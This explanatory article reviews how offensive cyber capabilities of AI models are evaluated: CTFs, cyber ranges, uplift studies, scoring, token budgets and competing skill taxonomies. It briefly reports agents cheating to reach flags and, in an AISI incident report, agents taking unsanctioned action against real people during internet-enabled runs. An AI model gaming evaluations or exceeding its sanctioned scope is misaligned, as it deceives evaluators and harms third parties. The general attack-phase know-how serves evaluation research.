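# Coverage of Offensive Cybersecurity Capabilities in Evaluations of AI Models

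## How the offensive cyber skills of AI models are tested

Governments, AI companies and specialist contractors use dangerous-capability evaluations to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. These evaluations test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm if someone misused it. Offensive cyber capability, the ability to carry out some part of a cyberattack, involves distinct skills. Finding a flaw in a program takes different knowledge from tricking an employee into handing over a password, and a model can be strong at one and weak at the other. Each kind of offensive work is called a task area. Evaluators usually run a set of tests, called an evaluation suite, that covers several task areas.

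A test suite's coverage is how many areas of skill it tests and how difficult its tasks get in each. The suite supports conclusions only about those areas and levels of difficulty. A joint test of OpenAI's model o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), then the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, had only partial coverage. The British institute had drawn up nine areas of cyber skill and a difficulty scale that ran up to a well-resourced nation state. Its 47 tasks left out social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) and knowledge of critical national infrastructure, and only two involved malicious code. Most tasks were at the level of a technical non-expert or of an apprentice with one to three years' experience, two were at expert level, and none were harder.

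The lack of tasks at the hardest levels mattered little in 2024, because o1 still failed more than half of the apprentice tasks and would presumably have failed harder ones. Such a gap starts to matter when a test is saturated, meaning that models solve nearly all of it and their scores no longer distinguish them. Omitting a skill such as social engineering is a problem even before saturation. The institutes observed that a model's skills usually correlate across tasks, but this supports only a rough guess at how o1 would have done at social engineering.

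### Who runs the tests

AI companies test their own models, often against thresholds they set themselves. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" cybersecurity level if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. In August 2026, the company reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level.

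Two government bodies do much of the outside testing. Britain established the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), succeeded the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Agreements with developers give CAISI this early access. The two bodies also work together, as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

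The remaining testers are contractors. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* explains that the company builds tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use to assess their models. Irregular keeps its tests private, which limits what outsiders can check but also keeps the answers out of the text developers use to train new models.

### The formats, from questions to real systems

In the easiest tests to run, a model answers hundreds of questions and software scores the answers. AISI described this method in 2024 as common for quick assessments. These knowledge tests can show that a model lacks the facts an attack would need, but not that it can use the facts it knows. For example, a model that correctly defines a class of software flaw may still be unable to find such a flaw in a large program.

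Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) are security puzzles in which the solver must act on a target system to recover a hidden string, the flag. In AI evaluations, the solver is an agent, meaning a model connected to software tools and run in a loop so that it can act, see the result and act again. Scoring is automatic because the flag is either right or wrong. Designers can write puzzles for many skills and difficulty levels. Puzzles from public competitions come with records of how human teams did, which help in judging difficulty, but a model may have seen the solutions in training. Privately written puzzles reduce that risk.

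Scores on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges have risen fast. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But a CTF tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack may chain dozens of steps across many machines.

Cyber ranges test whether an agent can chain steps together. A range is a simulated computer network in which an agent can safely attempt a multi-step attack. Each attack scenario is a series of dependent steps that together resemble a real operation. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A range can therefore measure how far an agent gets as well as whether it finishes. However, because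 the steps depend on each other, an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the skills the range was built to test. The same model failed a range that simulates industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure provided almost no evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

Ranges have also been easier than real targets. In July 2026 AISI acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alert. A newer range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

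Some testers point agents at real products. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular gave OpenAI's model concrete objectives against current off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared attack paths. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges and found several previously unreported flaws. Such successes are hard to attribute to puzzle design, but failures are harder to interpret because nobody knows in advance whether some of the targets have a flaw to find. Test conditions can still differ from ordinary use. For one challenge, Irregular switched off one of a browser's protective layers, and the model's attack would not have fully compromised the browser in its ordinary configuration.

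All of these formats test what a model does by itself, whereas an uplift study measures how much a model helps a person. The *Issue Brief* from Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual design, in which researchers divide people into two groups, give one group access to the model, and compare the results. The term "uplift" is ambiguous because many researchers use it for any change in human performance, while in AI safety it refers to gains that create or amplify risk. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing the label "human uplift study" with a description that names the system, outcome, population and comparison.

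Uplift studies come closest to measuring who becomes more dangerous with AI, but their results go out of date quickly. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. The researchers found no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to AI agents available in April 2026, and the agents solved each CTF in under an hour. The trial had measured people working with the assistants of 2025, whereas within months a novice could hand the whole task to an agent.

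### One test run, step by step

Most of these tests, apart from question lists and uplift studies, run on the same loop. US AISI and UK AISI set it out for o1:

1. The testing software sends the model a prompt containing the goal, a description of the available tools and a record of everything the agent has done so far. The goal can be very short. One British prompt gave an address and asked the agent to find the flag there.
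2. The model writes a response, and the software converts it into a command for one of the tools, such as a command line, a programming language or a file editor.
3. The software runs the command in an isolated environment and adds the output to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the agent submits the correct flag or uses up its allowance, which in the American tests was 100 messages.

Testers can change a task's difficulty without changing the target software by varying the information they give the agent. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a survey of public benchmarks, describes setups in which the agent receives only the vulnerable code and easier ones in which it also receives the official patch or a description of the flaw. Two scores on the same software can therefore measure quite different skills.

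Automatic scoring is fast but coarse. An agent that finds a flaw but fails to exploit it gets the same zero as one that finds nothing, unless the testers award partial credit for intermediate steps. Agents also inflate their scores by reaching flags in ways the designers never intended. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Faults in the setup, by contrast, lower scores. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and found quality problems that included refusals and faulty tool use. A success rate alone doesn't show either kind of error, so careful evaluators read the transcripts.

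Tests are not always fully isolated, because some testers give agents the internet access a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with such access in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI now requires a positive justification before it grants internet access.

### Attempts, budget and agent design

A model's output is partly random, so an agent may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. Evaluators run each task several times and report the results in one of two ways. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose an agent tries four tasks five times each and succeeds five times on the first, twice on the second, once on the third and never on the fourth. It succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts,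 so pass@1 is 40%. It solved three of the four tasks at least once, so pass@5 is 75%.

The gap between pass@1 and pass@10 comes from tasks the agent solves unreliably. If the chance of success on one attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 10% and ten attempts, that is about 65%. In the American tests, o1 had a pass@1 of about 35% and a pass@10 of 45% on the same 40 tasks. The pass@10 figure had a standard error of 8 percentage points, which is large compared with o1's 10-point lead over the next best model.

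Which success rate matters depends on the attacker's situation. US AISI and UK AISI chose pass@10 because a user can often easily check whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't. This reasoning fits an attack on a copy of a program, which the attacker can repeat in private, better than an attack on a monitored network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

Scores also depend on the budget for each attempt, which testers usually cap in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular raised their caps well above the usual settings. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the score by roughly the same number of percentage points. A run at the higher cap cost only about $10 on average,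 but a full suite needs many tasks and repeated runs.

A low token cap affects results most on a suite's hardest tasks, because tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a model's success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the reported score is a lower bound on its ability. A suite that includes difficult tasks can therefore fail to test the skills they require if its cap is too low.

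The design of the agent software around the model can matter more than either. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 captured critical assets in 3 of 40 simulated networks with one agent framework and in 37 with another. Failure with a single framework is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the skill.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

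Companies release models with safeguards, including training to refuse harmful requests and filters that block them. Capability tests often run with some of these disabled, because otherwise a refusal would count as a failure and the score would mix what the model can do with what the released product permits. NIST states that developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. AISI disables filters as a trusted testing partner.

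The results describe the maximum ability that the testers could bring out, and AISI warns that its Zero Energy results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public use. How well the safeguards work must be tested separately. Models sometimes refuse tasks even with the filters removed. In one benchmark that *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* covers, the testers had special access for security work, but models still declined some tasks because of their training, which may have lowered their scores.

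### The attack chain and ATT&CK

To judge coverage, evaluators need a list of what an attack involves. Many start from the attack chain, the ordered phases of a typical cyberattack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses the seven-phase version from the defence company Lockheed Martin. An attacker gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), prepares the means of attack (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery), uses a weakness to make it work (exploitation), secures lasting access (installation), opens a channel for directing the compromised system (command and control) and pursues the goal, such as stealing data (actions on objectives). MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is more detailed. It sorts behaviour observed in real attacks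 into tactics, which are an attacker's aims, such as gaining initial access, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims, such as sending an email with a malicious attachment. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compared existing AI evaluations with these frameworks and found that testers had concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and done much less on reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access, where models also showed significant potential.

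## Ways of dividing offensive cyber work into areas

The attack chain and ATT&CK classify what attackers do by phase or aim. Evaluators want to know what a model is good at, and skills do not correspond closely to phases. Knowledge of operating systems is useful at almost every point in an attack, and a single phase, such as getting into a network, can require quite different skills. Published lists of task areas differ mainly in whether they are organized by the attacker's aims or by the skills involved, and in whether they also record the kind of system under attack.

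### Following the attacker's aims

The most direct method is to use ATT&CK's tactics as task areas, as *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) does. The paper considered several frameworks for describing attacks, including Lockheed Martin's, and chose ATT&CK as the most widely adopted and most comprehensive. The version it used had 14 tactics containing 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques. The benchmark has 15 new challenges, each for one technique, and was meant to include at least one for every tactic.

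In general terms, the 14 tactics are gathering information about a target, acquiring or building resources for the attack, getting in, running code, keeping access, gaining higher privileges, avoiding defences, stealing login details, exploring the compromised system, moving to other machines (lateral movement), collecting data, controlling compromised machines remotely, taking data out, and causing damage or disruption.

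With an outside list like this, anyone can check which tactics lack a challenge. The 3CB paper states that its challenges cover all 14 tactics, but its table assigns them to only 13. Privilege escalation and defence evasion appear twice, and resource development is missing. This may be a labelling error, since the results section gives one of the defence-evasion challenges the number of a technique that ATT&CK lists under resource development.

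Coverage of techniques is far thinner, since fifteen challenges amount to about 2% of the 637 entries. According to the paper, the set needs extending. Most tactics have only one challenge, so a failure might come from weakness in that kind of work or just from one hard puzzle. No model did well on every challenge, which is a good reason to report areas separately but not evidence that ATT&CK's tactics are the right areas.

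### The British institute's nine areas

The o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI includes the British institute's own list of nine areas, which it described as provisional. Most of them are skills:

- **Vulnerability discovery:** finding security flaws.
- **Vulnerability exploitation:** making use of flaws, often by writing short programs.
- **Social engineering:** gaining unauthorised access by manipulating people.
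- **Malicious code:** writing and using harmful software that keeps hold of a system or hijacks its resources.
- **Network operations:** using network technology for malicious ends.
- **Operating systems:** navigating and manipulating systems such as Linux and Windows.
- **Critical national infrastructure:** knowing how essential services and their suppliers' systems work, in ways that would help an attacker.
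- **Attack planning:** working out the steps of a complex attack.
- **Attack execution:** carrying out a long task that needs many skills and steps.

The institute noted that these areas differ in kind. Vulnerability discovery, vulnerability exploitation and social engineering matter at one phase, gaining initial access. Skill in network operations and operating systems helps at every step. Planning and execution concern the attack as a whole. The institute did not assign malicious code or critical infrastructure to any of these groups.

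These differences affect which skills a test can isolate. A puzzle can test the ability to find flaws on its own, because an agent can demonstrate that skill without using a network. Skill with operating systems is harder to isolate, and all but one of the institute's tasks in that area also required skills from another area. Reviewers rated each task's difficulty separately in every area it involved. One task, which asks the agent to break out of a restricted part of a system, is rated apprentice level for exploitation and operating systems but non-expert level for network operations. If an agent fails this task, the result alone does not show which of those skills it lacked.

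The British list has no separate areas for reconnaissance or staying hidden. In the same report, the American institute said future evaluations might need to measure reconnaissance before and after a break-in, keeping access, lateral movement and evading defences. This list is much closer to ATT&CK than the British one.

The same tests can also look broad or narrow depending on which list of areas is used. US AISI ran Cybench, a public set of 40 competition puzzles in six categories: cryptography, web, forensics, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works), binary exploitation (attacking compiled programs) and miscellaneous. US AISI and UK AISI placed these puzzles mainly under two of the nine British areas, finding flaws and exploiting them. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly treats cryptography, forensics,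 binary exploitation and web security as parts of one area, vulnerability discovery and exploitation. A suite can therefore cover all six puzzle categories and still leave most of the field untested.

The forum's report has five other areas: reconnaissance, social engineering, malicious code generation, tool usage (working with common security tools) and network operations. Network operations is a very broad area that includes moving through a network, gaining privileges, staying hidden and reaching an objective, activities that ATT&CK splits across several tactics.

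### What a model does and where it does it

Most of these lists do not separate a skill from the setting in which an attacker uses it. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a taxonomy from 2024 that the company updated in April 2025, makes that separation its starting point. A capability is the ability to apply cybersecurity knowledge to reach a certain goal, and the type of action or the goal defines it. A domain is the context in which someone applies the capability, and the environment or the obstacles define it. (The British institute uses "domain" for all nine of its areas, so the word means different things in the two documents.)

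Irregular illustrates the difference with reconnaissance. Before an attack, the attacker works from outside, using public information and whatever the target has exposed to the internet. Once inside the network, the attacker studies internal files and traffic to decide where to go next. The goals are similar, but the work differs so much that a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

The taxonomy has five capabilities at its top level. Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance means finding information about a target and using it. Tool and malware development means writing software specifically for attacks. Execution and tool usage means carrying out routine steps with existing tools, including ordinary ones already on the target system. Operational security means staying hidden during an operation and being hard to identify afterwards. Infection vectors means gaining access by making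 part of a system behave in an unintended way, including through software flaws and social engineering. A separate and deliberately incomplete list of domains includes industrial and critical infrastructure, mobile devices, long-running operations against a network, and attacks through a supplier.

Coverage can be mapped on a grid, with capabilities down the side and domains across the top. A suite with one good test of each of the five capabilities, all set in a long operation against one company's office network, would cover every capability but fill only 5 of the 20 cells. It would provide no evidence about phones, industrial equipment or supply chains. The real number of cells is uncertain, because Irregular's domains overlap and the company offers them only as examples. Some cells also matter less than others. Still, a result for reconnaissance means little unless the reader knows which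 domain it was tested in. Difficulty adds a third dimension.

ATT&CK is similarly divided into collections for ordinary business technology, mobile devices and industrial control systems. 3CB used only the business collection, so its challenges would cover just one of these three areas even if they included every tactic.

By Irregular's definitions, the British list mixes the two dimensions. Critical national infrastructure is a setting in which an attacker could exploit flaws, plant malicious code or deceive staff, but the list includes it as a ninth item of the same type as those skills. The British institute also framed this item as knowledge, whereas Irregular set out to measure practical skill.

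Other papers use different dimensions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) analyses cyber offence by environment, threat source (who might misuse the model) and capability. "Environment" covers the attacker's circumstances and resources, such as those of a secret state operation that works from isolated servers and has a private stock of undisclosed flaws. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on using differences in access to AI to help defenders, adopts Irregular's definition of a capability but describes capabilities as whole jobs, such as finding and analysing software flaws as a security researcher would. This helps in deciding which defenders should get a tool, but a job combines many skills, so it is a coarse unit for finding gaps in an evaluation suite.

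Irregular's third list covers what it calls cyber-strengths. These are rare skills, knowledge or access that would let an attacker launch many more attacks or reach targets that are normally well protected. Examples include the ability to break common encryption and access to a major software company's internal documentation. An attacker might get such documentation in ways unrelated to a model's ability, so some cyber-strengths are awkward to include in a test of models.

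### The six capabilities of SOLVE+

Irregular's earlier scoring system, SOLVE, rates the difficulty of challenges in vulnerability research and exploit development. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, published in 2026, adds four capabilities so that evaluators can score whole scenarios. The full set is:

- **Vulnerability research:** finding flaws in code.
- **Exploit development:** turning a flaw into a working means of attack.
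- **Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance:** finding information inside and outside the target, connecting it and putting it to use.
- **Operational security:** understanding the defences, avoiding them and leaving few traces.
- **Social engineering:** researching people and deceiving them with a convincing story.
- **Planning, orchestration and operational diversity:** breaking an objective into ordered tasks, managing how they depend on each other and combining varied tools and skills over the whole operation.

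Irregular chose its six capabilities by three criteria. Coverage means that attackers commonly need each capability and that together the six include most of what there is to evaluate. Distinction means that an evaluator can easily tell which capability an agent is showing, and at what level. Practicality means balancing detailed reporting with routine use. The company broke documented attacks into steps, grouped similar skills, and compared the result with existing frameworks such as ATT&CK. It then split the capabilities into 21 sub-capabilities, partly to check that nothing significant was missing.

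The criteria conflict. Irregular could have divided reconnaissance into research on public sources, research inside a network and activity on a single machine, but it kept one capability for practicality. A reconnaissance score in SOLVE+ therefore doesn't show whether the work was outside or inside a network, a distinction the company had used to explain domains. A reader may be able to tell from the step that received the score, but not from the capability's name.

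More surprisingly, the criterion of distinction leads SOLVE+ to leave out lateral movement, even though almost every attack scenario involves it, ATT&CK makes it a tactic, and 3CB has a challenge for it. Irregular reasons that logging in to another machine with valid credentials shows little skill. The company wants to know whether an agent can find the credentials, which is reconnaissance, and do so without setting off alarms, which is operational security. Separating these skills makes them easier to diagnose, but a defender who wants to know whether a model can spread through a network must combine several scores.

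Irregular also left out anything that requires being physically near a target, reasoning that AI systems cannot currently do it, though it accepts that such work can be critical to an operation's success. The company considers no seventh capability important enough to justify the added complexity, but it may revise the set. An early version of Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, shared only with selected partners, used the shorter heading "Planning & Orchestration". The public version is still version 0.5.

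### General coding and malware

Irregular leaves coding out of the taxonomy, although attackers write a good deal of code and the company agrees that coding ability probably correlates strongly with cyber capability. It sees no clear place to stop if correlated skills are included, since one could argue that English is critical too. Cyber tasks already test coding indirectly, for example when an agent has to write a program to analyze large traffic logs. The company also thinks the industry gives coding tests enough attention. For SOLVE+, Irregular adds that including general skills risks diluting the cyber signal, which is harder to evaluate.

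Some sources count general skills as well as specialised cyber skills. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* assesses coding, reasoning, mathematics and several other general abilities alongside cyber skills, because an agent needs both to carry out a cyber task. Frontier Model Forum's published table of cyber benchmarks cited by its member companies includes SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary software engineering that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all cite.

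A coding score is useful evidence about how dangerous a model might become, but it is a misleading measure of coverage, because a suite could appear to cover one more area without testing any part of an attack. Irregular has the better argument on this point, but its policy of testing coding indirectly, through cyber tasks, can make failures harder to interpret. An agent may fail a task because it programs badly, and evaluators then need a separate coding score to interpret the failure.

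Malware development is the hardest case for this rule because much of the work is ordinary programming. The British institute, the Frontier Model Forum, and Irregular all make it a separate area. So do Rodriguez and colleagues, who group their results into operational security, vulnerability exploitation, malware development, and information gathering and reconnaissance. Irregular acknowledges that malware development could be dismissed as too close to general coding, but says that in its experience the skill is distinct enough to evaluate separately.

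The same company, Irregular, made the opposite choice in SOLVE+. It argues there that malware development breaks down into software engineering, operational security (such as avoiding detection software) and finding or exploiting flaws, and SOLVE+ scores only the cyber parts.

The two decisions serve different purposes, which makes them easier to reconcile. The taxonomy lists things to test, so some overlap between its items does little harm. SOLVE+ combines scores into a measure of a scenario's difficulty, so scoring malware as well as operational security could count the work of avoiding detection twice. But SOLVE+ doesn't score the engineering involved in building malware at all, so it would underestimate the difficulty of a scenario that is hard mainly because the agent must build complicated malicious software.

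Irregular itself sees considerable value in dedicated malware tests, separate from coding tests, for instance before a model's release. AI companies' risk thresholds are another reason to have such tests. In January 2026, according to Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's and Microsoft's thresholds both included the development of complex malware. A test suite that took its areas only from SOLVE+ might not test this directly.

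### Planning

Irregular's earlier taxonomy excludes reasoning, planning and orchestration because they are not unique to cybersecurity, even though the company found that weakness in them commonly holds AI systems back. It still monitored these skills during its evaluations. The later SOLVE+ includes planning as one of its six capabilities. Irregular now describes planning as the "glue" that turns separate tasks into an operation, and scores it once for a whole scenario instead of at each step.

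The change was made because SOLVE+ scores scenarios. A single focused task requires little planning, but in a scenario with many dependent steps, an agent might be able to do each step in isolation and still lose track of the whole. None of the other five capabilities covers that difficulty.

UK AISI had included long attacks from the start, with separate areas for planning and execution. This separation accounts for agents that can plan a sensible attack but cannot carry it out. However, US AISI and UK AISI expected results in these areas to correlate with those on long software-development tasks, which supports Irregular's original view that planning is largely a general ability. The o1 tests could not settle whether it is, because UK AISI had not designed them to assess planning and execution comprehensively.

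If planning is mostly a general skill, including it in SOLVE+ seems inconsistent with excluding software engineering. The best argument for including it is the coverage criterion, since attackers need planning in almost every long operation. Planning is also partly specific to cyberattacks, because "operational diversity" refers to the range of tools and environments an operation spans. A model could be good at organising a long programming project but have little practice at combining those tools and environments.

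Some writers use "planning" more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum includes help with attack planning among the abilities that may signal a dangerous model, but its examples are gathering public information about threats and collecting information on particular targets, which would count as reconnaissance in most of the other lists. A company could therefore report that it tested planning without ever requiring an agent to put steps in order.

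### Social engineering

Evaluators broadly agree that social engineering is part of offensive cyber work but disagree about how to classify it. The British institute, Frontier Model Forum and SOLVE+ treat it as a separate area. Irregular's taxonomy puts it under infection vectors, along with finding and exploiting software flaws.

That grouping makes sense if areas are defined by the attacker's goal, because a deceptive email and a software exploit can both get an attacker into a system. It makes much less sense if areas are defined by the type of action, because an evaluator can easily tell whether an agent has written a convincing message or analysed a program. Irregular's definition of a capability allows either basis, but SOLVE+'s distinction criterion favours a separate area. The early version of SOLVE+ also called its capabilities "fundamentally different in nature".

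When results appear under a broad heading, readers can miss that nobody tested persuasion. For example, an evaluator could report results for infection vectors after testing only software flaws. In 3CB, the challenge for the initial access tactic involves email, but the simulated target opens every link it receives and the agent has this information in advance, so the agent never has to persuade anyone. Rodriguez and colleagues include phishing (using deceptive messages to steal information or gain access) among their typical attacks, but none of their four groups of results is for social engineering.

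There is also a practical argument for leaving social engineering out of an automated suite. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that automated tests are limited in this area, and UK AISI planned to also use uplift studies and expert probing. These limits are a reason to test social engineering by other methods, and giving it its own line in the list lets readers see when no one has done so.

Irregular's taxonomy excludes the use of human agents and purchases on hidden online markets, leaving them to other kinds of evaluations. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could run an entire criminal operation would also need results from those evaluations.

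### The lists side by side

The lists sometimes use similar names for different work. In the British list, "vulnerability discovery" means finding flaws. Irregular calls that work "vulnerability research". Since April 2025, it has used "Vulnerability Discovery and Identification" to mean recognising that a target has a known flaw and judging how useful the flaw would be. The table is therefore organised by kind of work rather than by name. "Separate" means that a list gives the work at least one area of its own.

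| Kind of work | British list, from US AISI and UK AISI | Taxonomy, from Irregular | Frontier Model Forum | SOLVE+, from Irregular | 3CB, using ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | No area | Separate | Separate | Separate | Two tactics, for work before and after entry |
| Finding flaws | Separate | Part of infection vectors | One area with exploitation | Separate | No tactic of its own |
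| Exploiting flaws | Separate | Part of infection vectors | One area with finding flaws | Separate | Spread over several tactics |
| Social engineering | Separate | Part of infection vectors | Separate | Separate | Part of initial access, with no persuasion needed |
| Malware development | Separate | Separate, with other attack tools | Separate | Excluded | No tactic of its own |
| Staying hidden | No area | Separate | Part of network operations | Separate | Defence evasion |
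| Working within networks and operating systems | Two areas | Mainly execution and tool usage | Network operations and tool usage | Spread over other capabilities | Spread over several tactics |
| Planning and sustaining a long attack | Two areas | Excluded | Part of network operations | Separate | No tactic |
| Critical infrastructure | Separate, as knowledge | A domain, not a capability | No area | No area | Outside the ATT&CK collection it used |

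## Choosing what to test from records of real attacks

Few evaluators have the time or money to test every task area well. Rodriguez and colleagues propose choosing tests by how much AI could reduce the time, money or skill that attackers need. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could make work that used to be slow, expensive or too hard for less skilled attackers dramatically easier. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for example, can take specialists months. If a model did that work in a day, many more people could carry out the attack, whereas help with a step that was already easy would change little.

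The team also wanted results that defenders could act on. A high score on a reverse-engineering puzzle is evidence of a powerful skill, but a company cannot tell from it whether to change its software, its emergency procedures or nothing. Learning that one phase of a common attack had become much cheaper would be more useful.

In this method, evaluators first assemble a "basket" of typical attacks and find the phases that cost attackers most. They then choose tests for those phases and use the results to estimate how much a model lowers the cost. The term "basket" comes from inflation measurement, in which statisticians track the price of a representative basket of goods.

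### The basket of attacks

Much of the data came from Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's unit for tracking attackers. The group had catalogued over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which show what attackers already ask AI to do, and had a large dataset of cyber incidents, which shows how attacks unfold. The team wanted a set of attacks that varied by method, target and motive, so that it included both espionage and extortion, for instance.

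Three criteria decided which types of attack went into the evaluation: how common the attack is, how much damage it does, and how much attackers would probably gain from AI. To judge likelihood, the team relied on the group's analysis of AI use by known hacking groups, many of them state-backed, from more than 20 countries. Seven types made the final list:

- phishing, as in the 2016 leak of emails from the Democratic National Committee
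- malware, such as the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties
- SQL injection, which attacks a website's database through the site's own input fields
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, as Stuxnet did in 2010
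- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit

SQL injection qualifies largely because it is so common, and zero-day attacks because their consequences are severe. Evaluators can check both judgements against records. The third criterion requires a forecast, which Rodriguez and colleagues support mostly with statements about what AI "could" do, such as automating the discovery of flaws.

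The seven types also overlap. SQL injection is a way into a system, malware is a tool, and denial of service is an outcome. Stuxnet, the example of a zero-day attack, was also malware. The overlap does little harm when choosing tests, but it limits the comparison with inflation, where each item in the basket is weighted by its share of total spending.

### Finding the bottlenecks

Rodriguez and colleagues describe a bottleneck as a phase in which the attacker faces serious obstacles and the defender has a better chance to intervene. They list four possible causes: the time, labour and specialised knowledge required, and the difficulty of repeating the attack on a larger scale.

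The team drew its first list of candidates from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, whose records reconstruct attacks phase by phase. For zero-day attacks, the candidates included finding the flaw, building a reliable exploit and attacking before the software's maker issues a fix. For denial of service, they included hiding the source of the attack. The paper's appendix lists candidates for six of the seven attack types, but not for cross-site scripting.

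To check the candidates, the team asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the cost of 13 well-known attacks. All 13 dated from 2010 or later, and each had caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-level espionage. They included Stuxnet, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, NotPetya and the 2020 SolarWinds breach. The study worked like this:

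1. Each expert took two attacks and read a detailed account of what the attacker did and achieved in every phase.
2. For each phase, the expert estimated the working days and direct expenses needed to repeat it, giving a range and a confidence rating. The imagined attacker was a cyber expert of median skill at Google who had no AI tools.
3. The expert also estimated the minimum that a sophisticated attacker would need, so that the original attackers' mistakes would not inflate the cost.
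4. Seven attacks had two experts each, who read each other's reasoning and could revise their figures. The other six had one expert, and a second person commented anonymously on the estimates.
5. The team converted working days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and counted as a bottleneck any phase that took at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
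|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The shares must be averages over all 13 attacks, not just those in which the phase was a bottleneck, because four of the shares are below the 10% line. On these figures, a model that did all the weaponization work for free would cut the cost of an attack by 36% on average, while one that did all the installation work for free would cut it by 3%.

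One attack, SolarWinds, skews the third row. Without it, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500, and the average share falls to 11%. If the averages cover all 13 attacks, the experts must have estimated that this phase of SolarWinds cost about $6.6 million.

The study also measures only part of what the team means by a bottleneck. Working days and expenses capture time and labour, but they barely capture specialised knowledge, because the study assumes the attacker already has it. The hardest phase for an amateur may be one that a Google expert finishes in an afternoon. A test suite based on an expert's time and expenses could therefore miss the help that would matter most to a novice. This matters because most AI companies' risk thresholds, according to Frontier Model Forum, concern help for low-skilled attackers.

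### Fifty challenges for the bottlenecks

The team took its 50 challenges from a library of unpublished tests at Pattern Labs, which later became Irregular. Each challenge targets at least one skill relevant to the bottlenecks. Twelve are hard, 28 are medium, 8 are easy, and the other 2 only check that a model can follow basic instructions. Experts set the difficulty levels using their own judgement and comparisons with public tasks.

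The challenges come in three forms. In some, the agent is confined to a single service or machine and must find and exploit a flaw there, which isolates that skill. In others, it must carry out an operation without triggering detection software. In the rest, it pursues a broader objective in a simulated network and usually has to combine several skills.

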